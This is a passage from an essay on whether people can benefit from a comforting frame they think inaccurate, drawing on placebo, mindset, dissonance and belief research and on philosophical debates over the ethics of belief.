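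The groups still differed after Buergler and colleagues took these expectations into account. The researchers suggest that other processes contributed, such as a learned association between pills and relief, which even an imagined pill might trigger. That would resemble Gendler's alief, a response that a cue triggers regardless of what the person believes. But one short questionnaire measures expectation imperfectly, and expectation that it missed may explain some of the remaining difference. Disappointment may also explain some of it, since about half of the control group reported feeling disappointed when they learned their assignment.

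Schienle and Kogler (2024), in *Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos*, also tested an imaginary placebo in a study of 183 people who looked at unpleasant pictures. Two groups swallowed inert pills, a third imagined the treatment and a fourth used reappraisal. The groups did not differ in how they felt, or in pulse and blood pressure. Because every group had some treatment, the four methods may have worked equally well or not at all.

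### Choosing how to think about stress

Many frames, unlike pills, include a claim about a person's life. In psychology, a *mindset* is a simplified general assumption that shapes what someone expects and how she responds. One example is "stress is enhancing", the view that stress tends to improve health, performance and growth. Earlier experimenters encouraged this mindset by showing people only evidence in its favour. The training in *Evaluation of the “Rethink Stress” Mindset Intervention* (Crum, Santoro and colleagues, 2023) is more open. It covers evidence that stress can harm as well as help, explains that mindsets can be self-fulfilling, and invites people to choose the helpful mindset because it is useful, whether or not it is always true. It then teaches three steps: acknowledge stress, welcome it and use it.

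In the first experiment, 239 employees of a large finance company took part in early 2009, amid mass layoffs. Four weeks after a two-hour class, those who had attended agreed more strongly than those on a waiting list that stress is enhancing, reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, and thought they worked better with others. They did not report doing more or better technical work, or being more satisfied with life overall. The second experiment used an online version with about 170 employees of a technology company. The changes in mindset and symptoms appeared again, but the reported improvement in working with others did not. In both experiments, the training explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in how people's symptoms changed.

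The third experiment compared open training with one-sided persuasion. Some participants took the online training, which lasted about an hour and told them about the harms of stress. Others watched ten minutes of videos about only its benefits, and a waiting control group did neither. Participants rated eight statements, such as "Experiencing stress improves health and vitality", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with the scores on negative statements reversed. Those who were told about the harms still came to see stress more positively. Their average rose from 1.41 to 2.87, compared with a rise from 1.30 to 2.41 after the one-sided videos.

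One to two weeks later, everyone watched a video and read a Mayo Clinic article about the damage that stress does. Scores then fell at a similar rate in both groups. People who had taken the open training still scored 0.45 points higher after adjusting for starting scores, but only because their scores had risen more earlier. It is therefore fairer to say that the open approach produced a bigger initial change than to call it more sustainable, as Crum and colleagues do.

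That decline is some evidence of belief. Someone who had chosen the mindset purely for its usefulness, after a warning that she would meet contrary evidence, would have little reason to change her answers when the evidence arrived. These participants behaved as people do when they hold an opinion and hear an argument against it. (The article may also have just made the harms of stress more prominent when they answered.)

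Eight months later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 60% of participants answered again. Those who had taken the open training averaged 2.12, where 2 means "neither agree nor disagree", compared with 1.67 for the one-sided videos and 1.52 for the control group. They also reported fewer symptoms and less negative feeling than the control group. On average, the trained participants had moved from mildly disagreeing that stress is good for them to a roughly neutral view, which is close to what the training had told them about the evidence. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting an overly gloomy belief.

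Uneven dropout also weakens the comparison between the two methods. Crum and colleagues expected many people to drop out of the longer course, so they assigned half of all participants to it and a quarter to each of the other groups. Even so, only 83 of the final 299 had taken the course, against 106 who saw the videos and 110 controls. People willing to finish an unpaid hour on the value of mindsets were probably more receptive than average.

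A later trial used a similar method to present the pandemic as a possible source of growth. Barrera, Straube and colleagues showed one group videos about the power of mindsets and the ways people often grow after catastrophes, then asked them to write about their own views. A control group watched videos about the history of the pandemic. According to Stanford University's *Study shows mindset shift curbs depression after catastrophe*, the first group reported less depression three months later. Their blood also contained less C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Politeness could more easily affect a questionnaire score than this marker. The researchers did not ask participants to ignore the harm the pandemic had done.

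How far to trust that trial depends partly on how many people dropped out. ICPSR, which archives the data, lists 548 randomised adults, whereas HealthDay (2025) gives groups of 226 and 153, or 379 in total. The result also needs replication. As in the stress studies, participants saw real evidence for the frame, so the result does not show that the frame would have helped people who thought it was false.

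### Can a mindset be true or false?

In *Mindset Regulation*, Evans and Crum (2024) call mindsets "specific types of beliefs", but in the same passage they say that the mindsets people adopt are "not necessarily true or false". Beliefs can normally be true or false. If mindsets can't be, it would make little sense to ask whether participants believed theirs.

Their claim is plausible for a slogan like "Stress is enhancing", which doesn't specify how much stress, for whom or in what respect. "Stress can be enhancing" and "stress can be debilitating" are both true, so someone who repeats either one isn't mistaken. But people answering the questionnaire say whether stress improves health and vitality, which is vague but can still be true or false. A nurse who concludes that another month of double shifts will do her good could be badly wrong. Other mindsets are even more clearly about facts.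 The *growth mindset*, for example, concerns whether people can increase their intelligence, which is an ordinary factual question.

Perhaps the idea is that mindsets make themselves true, as confidence does for the climber whose survival depends on it, but they would need very large effects to do so. If stress helped everyone who thought it would help and harmed everyone who thought it would harm them, both groups would be right. An effect that explains 3% or 4% of the variation in symptom changes is far too small for that. For most people, how they think about stress will only slightly change how harmful it is.

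Evans and Crum also advise anyone who wants to adopt a new mindset to look for evidence that supports it, such as research on the benefits of stress or memories of growing through hardship. If mindsets were neither true nor false, nothing would count as evidence for them, and Evans and Crum would have no reason to recommend this. The advice makes more sense as an indirect way to acquire a belief, much like Pascal's.

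### Believing that a frame helps

These studies show fairly well that people can benefit from a frame without being deceived about it. They do not show that people can benefit without believing anything relevant. A person may not believe the frame itself ("this pill is medicine" or "stress is good for me") but still believe that using it will help ("I will feel calmer if I take this pill").

Students with imaginary pills almost certainly lacked the first belief, and many probably had the second. In the stress training, people acquired some of both. Crum and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement, from 1 to 6, with statements about the power of mindsets, for example that stress would be more likely to help them if they thought it would. The average rose from 3.82 to 5.22 after the open training, and from 3.59 to 4.41 after the one-sided videos, even though the videos did not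 discuss mindsets.

It is less certain that this second belief made the mindset last. Crum and colleagues found no sign that it did in the analysis they had planned in advance, but they did find one in a different analysis, which they chose after seeing that result (*p* = 0.021). Evans and Crum also mention a study in which a stress course helped educators more if they already believed they could control their mindsets, but they cite it as a manuscript in preparation.

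The two beliefs respond to different evidence. If the finance department tells the woman that the budget grew, she has to give up the budget explanation, but she could still be right that thinking well of her managers helps her sleep. A week of lying awake would count against the second belief but not the first. She might sensibly refuse to bet on the budget but still bet £10 that she will sleep better this week. Her confidence that she will sleep better could also make her slightly more likely to do so.

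A cleaner test would offer people a frame without promising that it works, and ask them before and after how likely they think it is to be true and how likely it is to help. The eight open-label comparisons without an encouraging script come closest to this, but they are too few to answer the question.

For the woman, the evidence is most encouraging about her friend's novel, because imagining a chapter is much like imagining a pill. It also offers some support for her mentor's advice, since the stress training drew attention to facts that people had overlooked. It is least relevant to the budget explanation, because none of these researchers asked people to adopt a specific claim about their own past they thought was probably false, and then checked whether it made them feel better.

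## Does living by a frame lead to believing it?

Suppose the woman writes Monday's email assuming that money was the obstacle, and it goes well. She makes the same assumption at the next team meeting, and when an old friend asks about the promotion, she says it was the budget. By spring she has treated the explanation as true for months. Pascal expected this kind of conduct to lead to belief. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested the idea over short periods by getting people to say things they don't believe and then asking what they think.

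### Speaking against one's own opinion

Irving Janis and Bert King ran one of the first of these experiments in 1954. Male students met in groups of three. Each gave an informal talk on one topic, from an outline that Janis and King had prepared, and listened while the other two gave theirs. The topics called for predictions, such as how many cinemas would survive the arrival of television and how soon someone would find a cure for the common cold. Each outline argued for an estimate far from those most students had given a few weeks earlier. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the outline than the listeners did. The exception was the cold cure, where the speakers had improvised little beyond the outline. Janis and King thought the speakers on the other two topics had convinced themselves by thinking up arguments.

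Leon Festinger explained this differently, with his theory of *cognitive dissonance*. People are uncomfortable when they have thoughts that conflict, such as "that task was dull" and "I told her it was fun", and they try to reduce the discomfort, for example by deciding that the task was quite fun. They have less need to do this if they had a good reason to lie. The dissonance depends on *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is the weight of the thoughts that conflict with what someone said and *C* is the weight of the thoughts that support saying it. If *D* is 4, a poor reason worth 1 gives 0.8, and an excellent reason worth 12 gives 0.25. A small bribe should therefore change someone's opinion more than a large one.

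Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this prediction on 71 men at Stanford. Each spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray with one hand, then half an hour turning square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an accomplice, that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know what they had been paid asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5. Men who had told no lie averaged −0.45, those who had lied for $20 averaged −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 averaged +1.35.

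These averages come from 20 men in each group, after Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 others. Five were suspicious, three refused the money, two told the accomplice that the tasks were actually boring, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group. People who refuse to go along with a lie are probably the least likely to believe it later, so leaving more of them out of one group could have created part of the difference.

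### What survived replication

Later experimenters usually varied choice instead of money. They had students write an essay supporting a policy they opposed, reminding some that they could refuse and simply telling the others to write it. On the standard account, students who felt free to refuse would have no excuse for what they wrote, so they would change their opinions more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) based its test on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten students in each condition and found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40).

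The replication recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the unpopular policy. A third group wrote about other policies, giving the researchers a comparison without conflict. The students rated their support for the unpopular policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and most had also rated it at least a week earlier.

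| What the students did | Average support before | Average support after | Average change in those asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to | 1.66 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 1.62 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

Choice made no detectable difference to the students' opinions after writing (*d* = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The instructions did affect how free they felt to decline, which the first group rated at 6.50 out of 9 and the second at 4.44. A critic could argue that the second group hardly felt forced, since 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, though this was the usual way of varying choice and had supposedly produced large effects for decades. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentators, Sleegers (2024) points to small samples and a lack of open-science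 practices across dissonance research.

Arguing for the policy did have an effect. Students who had done so supported it more than those who had written about something else (*d* = 0.26). The gap was about half a point, and both groups of essay writers remained strongly opposed to the policy. Students also rated the policy straight after writing, so even this shift may not have lasted.

### Why arguing changes opinions

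Dissonance is one possible explanation for the part that survived. Daryl Bem proposed another, *self-perception*, in the 1960s. He thought people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they have done. A man paid $20 to praise a dull task can see that he did it for the money, but a man paid $1 may conclude that he quite liked the task. Janis and King gave a third explanation, that people who look for arguments find some and are persuaded by them.

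Vaidis and colleagues think that the students' feelings count against self-perception, which does not involve discomfort. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted while writing than those who wrote about other policies (2.61 against 1.89 on a five-point scale, in the group that was free to refuse). However, the more conflicted a student in that group felt, the less she supported the policy afterwards. If people changed their minds to relieve the conflict, one would expect the opposite. Dissonance theorists can answer that students who had changed their minds would no longer remember feeling so bad. Still, the discomfort may have had nothing to do with the change.

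The finding that choice made no difference seems a bigger problem for self-perception, since an observer would learn little about someone's views from an essay she had been told to write. It is not a problem for the third explanation, because a student who has to find three reasons for higher fees will find them whether or not she could have refused.

Older experiments give that explanation only patchy support. Festinger and Carlsmith recorded what their participants told the accomplice, and raters found the $1 group no more inventive or persuasive than the $20 group. In an experiment with speeches, reported in *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change*, people who improvised more did not change their attitudes more, and choice had no overall effect. In *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, improvising a role changed attitudes more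 than passive exposure did, but only when the issue was important.

People may not need to come up with any arguments. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked students whether college education should be general or specialised, then told them they would have to write in favour of one side. The students judged whether ten statements about the issue were valid, and the experiment ended before anyone wrote an essay.

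In the main experiment, with 50 students, those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the others. On an index from −10 (all for general education) to +10 (all for specialised), students who favoured general education averaged −3.87 if they expected to defend it and 0 if they expected to argue against it. Their final opinions were 6.87 and 10.15 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 20 where higher scores favoured specialised education. Greenwald concluded that role-playing persuades people largely because it gets them to judge the other side's arguments without bias. Since each group had only 10 to 15 students, it would be safer to conclude that role-playing gets them to judge those arguments with less bias.

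Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) found a similar shift at international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. Debaters' factual estimates moved towards the side they had to defend, although they could earn money by being accurate. Neither raising the payment tenfold nor an hour of hearing both sides removed the effect. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it is good evidence of a change in credence, since the debaters had a financial reason to report what they believed.

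The woman is probably most likely to start believing her claim when someone challenges it. If her friend asks "Are you sure it was the budget?" and she answers with reasons, she may persuade herself a little. She might also consider evidence she had dismissed more fairly, which could make her credence of 0.2 more accurate. Given these results, though, it would be surprising if one conversation made her firmly believe a claim she thinks unlikely.

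### Saying what an audience wants to hear

The woman will also tell the story differently to different people. In "Saying Is Believing" (1978), Tory Higgins and William Rholes gave students a description of a man whose behaviour was partly ambiguous. He could be called persistent or stubborn, for example. The students then had to describe him to someone who knew him, after learning whether that person liked or disliked him. They wrote kinder descriptions when the person liked him. Later, they remembered the man as they had described him, and their own liking for him had shifted in the same direction. The distortion in memory was larger after about two weeks than on the first day. Students who knew the other person's opinion but never wrote a description did not show these effects.

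None of the students had to lie, because the words they chose between both fitted the facts. They then seem to have treated their own wording as evidence of what the facts were. The woman could do the same with the silence in the lift. If she describes it as "awkward" to a colleague who likes the managers, by summer she may remember it as embarrassment and forget that she once thought it was contempt.

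Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues later found that the effect on memory depends on why people adapt a description. In experiments published in 2008, people who adapted their message to earn money or to amuse the listener slanted it as much as others did, but their memories did not change to match it. Memories did change when people were trying to reach a shared understanding with the listener. In an earlier experiment, they did not change when the listener belonged to a group whose view the speakers had less reason to trust. On this evidence, the woman's own opinion probably won't change if she writes her manager a tactful email. She is more likely to change her mind by talking it over with a friend whose judgment she respects.

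### Practising for weeks or years

Writing an essay takes minutes, whereas a person can live by a frame for years. The psychologist George Kelly's *fixed-role therapy*, described in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955), falls in between, with the client playing a character for about two weeks. The client first writes a sketch of himself in the third person, as a sympathetic friend would. The therapist then writes a sketch of a character who has a different name and approaches people differently, but isn't meant to be the client's opposite or an ideal. A client who worries about whether he is timid or forceful might get a character who is mainly curious about what other people think. If the client finds the character believable and likeable, he plays him all day, at work and at home, and rehearses difficult scenes with the therapist.

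Kelly told clients to act as though they had gone away for a while and the character had taken their place. He thought the pretence made the experiment safer, because if it went badly, only the character had failed. At the end, clients drop the role and decide what to keep. So Kelly did not want clients to believe that they *were* the character, but he hoped they would find out that people respond differently to different behaviour, and that they could change more than they had thought.

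A client can come to believe both of those things on good evidence. If he asks his father a curious question and gets a friendly answer for the first time in years, he has learned something about his father. There are few controlled trials of the method. In a small one by Karst and Trexler (1970), treated students who feared public speaking became less anxious than untreated ones, but this does not show what they came to believe about themselves.

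The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has studied people who keep up a practice for much longer. In the 1980s she joined groups in London that practised magic, many of whose members were educated people with ordinary jobs. In *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989) she describes *interpretive drift*, a slow, often unnoticed change in how people interpret events as they become more involved in an activity. Newcomers might treat magic as a game or an experiment. They learned the symbolism and watched for coincidences after a ritual, and later found it natural to say that the ritual had worked. Their arguments for magic tended to come after this change.

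Luhrmann did the same exercises and had some of the same experiences. One morning she woke and saw six druids by her window. Practice seems to have changed her experience, but she never came to believe in magic. She was there as a researcher, went home to other researchers, and explained the druids as the result of months of visualising, which had made her mental images more vivid.

She found something similar in her fieldwork with the Vineyard, a group of evangelical churches in the United States, which she describes in *When God Talks Back* (2012). Members learn to recognise some of their thoughts as God's, for example when a thought is unexpected, brings peace and fits what they believe God is like. Some set out a second cup of coffee and talk to God as if he were across the table. They know this is partly pretending, but they also think God is really listening.

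In a later experiment, Luhrmann and colleagues randomly assigned more than a hundred Christians to different daily practices for a month. Those who prayed by imagining scenes from the Gospels afterwards reported more vivid mental images, and more moments of hearing or sensing something that was not physically there, than those who listened to lectures about the Gospels. The participants already believed in God, so the experiment shows that practice can make a belief more vivid, but not that it can produce one. The fieldwork can't fully show that practice produces belief either, because people who felt nothing when they prayed or cast spells may have left, and those who stayed may have been inclined to believe from the start.

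### How a filter moves belief without a false statement

The magicians Luhrmann studied learned to watch for coincidences, and many of the coincidences were real. A habit of watching for something can change what someone believes even if everything she notices is true.

Suppose the woman joins a new team and adopts the motto "look for the kindness". Her credence that her new colleagues are friendly starts at 0.5. She assumes that friendly acts make up 70% of incidents if her colleagues are friendly and 30% if they are not. By Bayes' rule, each friendly act multiplies her odds by 7/3 and each unfriendly act by 3/7. In her first month there are ten friendly acts and ten unfriendly ones. These cancel out, so her credence should still be 0.5.

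However, the motto leads her to notice every friendly act but miss some unfriendly ones. If she does not allow for this, her credence rises quickly.

| Unfriendly acts she misses | Acts she counts (friendly, unfriendly) | Odds that her colleagues are friendly | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 10, 7 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 10, 5 | 69 to 1 | 0.99 |

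Her mistake is to treat the fifteen acts she noticed as if they were all that happened. She is right about each incident she saw, and the motto contains no claim about her colleagues.

She can use the same motto without being misled. If she knows that five unfriendly acts went unnoticed, she adds them back and returns to 0.5. She does almost as well if she knows only that she tends to miss half of the unfriendly acts. About 82% of the acts she notices would then be friendly in a friendly team (0.7 out of 0.85), and about 46% in an unfriendly one (0.3 out of 0.65). She counted ten out of fifteen, or 67%, which is nearly as likely in an unfriendly team as in a friendly one. If she learns nothing more from the total number of acts she notices, her credence should be about 0.55.

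Real beliefs probably move less than this, though the error would be in the same direction. The calculation treats the incidents as independent, but one bad-tempered colleague might be responsible for six of the ten unfriendly acts, which would then be weaker evidence about her other colleagues. People also tend to update more cautiously than Bayes' rule requires.

A filter can also correct an earlier one. If the woman's hurt had made her miss half the *friendly* acts, she would have counted five against ten and ended at 0.01. Her mentor's advice to remember the praise might then bring her closer to the truth, much as Greenwald's students judged the statements more evenly when they expected to argue for the other side. So whether an emphasis reframe misleads her depends partly on what she was already overlooking.

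### Is understanding a claim already believing it?

Daniel Gilbert's "How Mental Systems Believe" (1991) suggests that a frame could lead to belief much faster. Gilbert prefers a view he attributes to Spinoza, that understanding a sentence already involves believing it, and that the reader can reject it only afterwards, with some effort. On the view he attributes to Descartes, by contrast, the reader first understands the sentence and then decides whether to believe it. If Gilbert is right, the woman briefly believes in the budget cut whenever she thinks about it, and she may not reject it if she is tired or distracted.

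Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested this in "You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read" (1993). Participants read reports of two robberies and knew that any text in red was false. The false statements made the crime sound worse in some reports and milder in others. Participants who could concentrate recommended prison terms of about seven years for the first kind of report and six for the second. Those who also had to watch for particular digits on the screen recommended about eleven and six. The distracted readers apparently took some of the red text as true.

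Later experiments suggest that this happens only with certain kinds of statement. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out that learning a claim is false often tells readers little, so they have little to remember except the claim itself. When knowing that a statement was false told readers something useful, interrupting them did not make them treat it as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people with relevant knowledge rejected false statements quickly, even when distracted. The woman knows a good deal about her managers, so she is unlikely to believe in the budget cut just because she has thought of it. She might more easily believe a claim about an unfamiliar subject, such as the physiology behind "nerves are fuel". Even then, a belief that lasts a second or two would fail the test of holding across situations.

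### When role-play stays role-play

Role-play seems least likely to turn into belief when the person has an obvious reason for it other than finding out the truth, and when she regularly steps out of the role. An actor has a script, an audience that knows it is watching a play, and a time to go home. Kelly's clients had a different name for the character and an end date. But remembering that a role was assigned does not fully protect someone from coming to believe it. The debaters knew they were playing a part, but they spent their time looking for reasons to think their side was right, and their beliefs still moved.

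This makes the budget explanation the riskiest of the four reframes to live by for long. It is a definite claim, people will ask her about it, and she will probably look for reasons to support it. Her friend's novel has none of these features, and she can enjoy it for years without thinking that anyone is writing her life. It could still influence what she notices, and people can pick up stray facts from fiction. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) found that people who read false facts in short stories later gave some of them as answers in a general-knowledge quiz.

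She could check whether her belief has drifted by using the £100 ticket that pays out if the finance records confirm the cut. In January her credence is 0.2, so the ticket is worth about £20 to her, and she writes that down. If she would pay £50 for it in June, and nothing has happened since except that she has kept telling people about the budget, then living by the frame has changed what she believes.

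## Is it reasonable to keep a useful frame one thinks inaccurate?

By June, the woman may have half talked herself into the budget explanation and be sleeping better for it. If a friend pointed out that she has learned nothing new about the money since January, she might reply that the belief helps her and harms nobody. Philosophers have disagreed for about 150 years over whether this kind of reply is good enough.

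### Clifford's rule and James's exception

William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many storms, puts his trust in Providence and stops suspecting the builders, until he sincerely believes that the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to his belief on his evidence. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since his fault lay in how he came by the belief.

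Clifford concludes that it is wrong, always and for everyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. The woman could object that nobody will drown if she is wrong about the budget. Clifford answers that no belief stays idle, because each makes a person readier to accept others like it and may one day affect what she does. He adds that people who believe whatever comforts them teach their friends to tell them comforting things. The woman's colleagues could easily stop mentioning what was wrong with her third project if they notice how much she likes the budget story. But Clifford needs the much stronger claim that *every* comforting belief makes a person more credulous, and he gives no evidence for it, though his own rule demands it.

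He is more relaxed about action. He says we often have a duty to act on probabilities, even when the evidence does not yet justify belief, because we get better evidence by acting and watching what follows. So he could let the woman write her manager a friendly email and see how the manager responds.

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replies that people sometimes cannot wait for the evidence. He calls a choice between two beliefs a *genuine option* if both seem possible to the person, she cannot avoid choosing, and the choice is momentous. When her intellect cannot settle a genuine option, James thinks she may let her feelings decide. Suspending judgment is also a decision, and it risks missing the truth. James also points out that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims. Clifford puts avoiding error first, and James thinks this shows only how much Clifford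 fears being duped.

Two people with the same evidence can reasonably differ in how readily they believe a claim, because they may weigh truth and error differently. Suppose a true belief is worth *T*, a false one is worth −*E*, and having no opinion is worth nothing. If a person's credence in the claim is *p*, the expected value of believing it is *pT* − (1 − *p*)*E*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *E*/(*T* + *E*). That threshold is 0.9 for someone who considers error nine times as bad as truth is good, and 0.5 for someone who weighs them equally.

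The model does not justify believing a claim she thinks is probably false. At a credence of 0.2, believing in the budget cut is worth 0.2*T* − 0.8*E*, while believing there was some other reason is worth 0.8*T* − 0.2*E*. The second is larger for any positive *T* and *E*. So if she cares only about truth and error, she will not pick the budget explanation, however little she minds being wrong.

James accepts a similar limit. He defends faith only in choices that the intellect cannot resolve, and says that the schoolboy who defined faith as believing "something that you know ain't true" misunderstands him. The woman can phone the finance department to find out, and she loses little by leaving the question open until then. James's argument applies better when she thinks about next year. He argues that whether someone comes to like me often depends on my assuming that they will, and he says much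 the same about who gains promotions. Like the climber's confidence, this sort of faith helps to bring about what is believed.

### Should usefulness count as a reason to believe?

Any good reason for the woman to believe in the budget cut must therefore be something other than its chance of being true. *Evidentialists* deny that such reasons exist. *Pragmatists* say that the benefits of a belief can be reasons for it. In *Against the New Evidentialists*, Susanna Rinard (2015) gives the example of a patient with a dangerous illness, whose chance of recovery is about 20% if she believes that she will survive and about 5% if she doesn't. The improvement in her chances isn't evidence that she will survive, since even at 20% she probably won't, but it does seem a good reason to believe that she will.

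Rinard (2017), in *No Exception for Belief*, compares believing with wearing a raincoat. She argues that if wearing one is rational exactly when it has the highest expected value, the same is true of holding a belief. She calls the general principle Equal Treatment. *Equal treatment for belief* (Rinard, 2018) defends it as an account of what people should believe. On her view, evidence usually matters, because true beliefs are usually useful, but a person has no other reason to follow it.

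Some evidentialists reply that a benefit can't be a reason for belief because it can't directly move anyone to believe. Nishi Shah says that Pascal's wager can only move a person to take steps, such as going to church, that may lead to belief. Thomas Kelly imagines a convert who later decides that the wager was a bad bet. The convert's belief in God would not disappear immediately, so Kelly infers that it was never based on the wager.

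Rinard answers by comparing believing to wearing socks. Warmth is a good reason to wear wool socks on a snowshoeing trip, but a walker who recognizes this still has to get them out and put them on. If her feet later get too hot, she keeps wearing them until she can sit down and take off her snowshoes. Her reason for wearing the socks works as indirectly as Pascal's reason for believing, and nobody concludes that it isn't a reason.

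An evidentialist can concede that the patient has a reason to *get herself* to believe, but deny that she has a reason to believe. Rinard thinks this is poor advice, because it could mean telling the patient both that she should take a pill that produces the belief and that she should not have the belief. The evidentialist may reply that he is describing what the evidence supports, not telling her how to live. Rinard admits that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, and that seems right.

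The woman can make progress without settling the dispute, because believing the budget-cut explanation may be a bad choice even for a pragmatist. In the earlier example, sending a friendly email had an expected value of 12, and turning down a job elsewhere had one of −20. If she believes the explanation, it will guide both decisions, for a total of −8. If she uses it only as a premise for the email, she gets 12. Believing it is therefore better only if the extra comfort is worth more than 20 to her.

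She also needs her credence of 0.2 to work this out. If she succeeds in raising it to 0.9, turning down the other job will seem to be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and she will no longer see what she loses by holding the belief. A pragmatist has to weigh a belief's benefits against its harms before she adopts it, and she will have trouble checking the result later.

### Thinking well of a friend

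Friendship makes a better test case than comfort, because many people think loyalty can require more than good behaviour. In an example from Laura Soter's *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (2025), Mateo hears that his best friend, Shelby, may have cheated in a statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her inner arm, where there is now a smudge of ink. Shelby did much better than usual, and she has cheated before and lied about it. Mateo thinks she probably cheated, but feels he owes it to her to believe she didn't.

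An evidentialist would tell him to believe what the evidence supports and to be loyal in what he says and does. *Partialists* such as Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud think that good friends sometimes believe against the evidence. Keller points out that people want a friend who really is on their side, not one who is merely good at pretending. Ordinary opinion gives partialists some support. Soter cites experiments by Cusimano and Lombrozo in which participants said that a wrongdoer's close friend should think better of the wrongdoer than the participants thought the evidence allowed.

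But a friend who thinks too well of Shelby may give her bad advice, and Mateo can't just decide to believe she is innocent. He could look harder for evidence in her favour, though he might not find any. He could also choose the kindest opinion that the evidence reasonably permits, but by now even that may not be kind.

In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter proposes that Mateo owes Shelby acceptance instead of belief. Soter models this on the way people suppress an emotion. Someone can be angry and still keep the anger out of her voice and decisions. Mateo can likewise go on thinking that Shelby probably cheated but stop that thought from having its usual effects. He doesn't work out what her grade will be on the assumption that she cheated, or brood about why she did it, and he tries to remember the times she surprised everyone by doing well. He has to keep this up for as long as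 he holds that opinion, and he may slip when he is busy or drunk.

This is broader than the lawyer's acceptance of a client's innocence, since it covers attention and memory as well as reasoning. Soter needs this breadth to answer the charge of insincerity. A man who defends Shelby in public while privately dwelling on her guilt is insincere. Mateo is changing how he thinks as well as how he acts, and he could even tell Shelby that the evidence looks bad but that he won't let it decide how he treats her or thinks about her.

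Acceptance this broad is likely to change what Mateo believes. If he keeps recalling Shelby's successes and avoids thinking about the last time she cheated, he is filtering his evidence, much as the woman did when she looked for kindness in her new team. Soter grants that acceptance may eventually change his beliefs, so the compromise is less stable than it looks. Mateo could accept Shelby's innocence only as a premise, which would keep his judgment intact but give her little of what she wanted from a friend. Doing everything Soter describes would give her much more, but he may end up believing against the evidence.

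The case also applies only partly to the promotion. Mateo makes the effort for Shelby's sake, and the difficulty is part of what makes it generous. The woman owes her managers no such loyalty, so she has to weigh the effort against her own relief. Soter notes that suppressing emotions over time can bring stress and anxiety, and suspects that suppressing a belief might too, though nobody has tested this.

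### When a false belief keeps someone learning

Lisa Bortolotti defends some irrational beliefs on the grounds that they help people gain knowledge, a benefit that should interest an evidentialist. In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs* (2020), she borrows the idea of innocence from the law, which may excuse what would normally be an offence when the person had no better choice. A belief is *epistemically innocent* if it significantly benefits the person as a knower and no less irrational belief available to them would have brought the same benefit.

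Bortolotti describes a man who lost the use of his limbs in a car accident and whose partner then left him. He became convinced that they were still together and had married. Bortolotti suggests that this delusion may have protected him from despair that would have stopped him talking to people and taking part in his rehabilitation. Although he was badly wrong about his relationship, he kept engaging with the world and learning from it. He gave up the belief as he recovered.

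A story like this is hard to check because nobody knows how he would have coped without the delusion. Bortolotti also doesn't call such beliefs rational or recommend that people cultivate them. The second condition is also hard to meet. The woman might meet it on the first night, if she was so upset that she would otherwise have resigned by email and spoken to nobody. By the next morning she had her mentor's remark about the two praised projects, which is true and may steady her nearly as well.

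### Do flattering beliefs really help?

Pragmatists argue that we may keep an inaccurate belief if it is useful, but this permission will rarely apply unless such beliefs are useful fairly often. For a long time, psychological research seemed to show that they are. Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in "Illusion and Well-Being" (1988) that most healthy people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They thought these *positive illusions* help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

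Much of the evidence was that most people rate themselves as better than average. If 80 out of 100 drivers say they are better than the median driver, at least 30 must be wrong. But researchers can't tell from the survey which ones are wrong, so they can't tell whether the mistaken drivers are happier. To find out, they have to compare each person's opinion of herself with an outside standard.

Colvin, Block and Funder (1995) compared people's descriptions of themselves with those given by friends and trained assessors. Those who flattered themselves tended to strike others as socially unskilled and poorly adjusted. Robins and Beer (2001) followed students through college and found that those who overestimated their academic ability felt better in the short term. But over the following years, their self-esteem and interest in their studies declined, and they did not earn better grades.

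The evidence does not fully support the critics. Dufner and colleagues (2019) combined many such studies and found that people who think too well of themselves tend to report better psychological adjustment, but the findings on how well they get on with others were more mixed. Part of this link could be an artefact, because people who rate their talents generously may also rate their happiness generously. Mild self-flattery probably goes with feeling somewhat better, but it seems much less likely to make people good at things.

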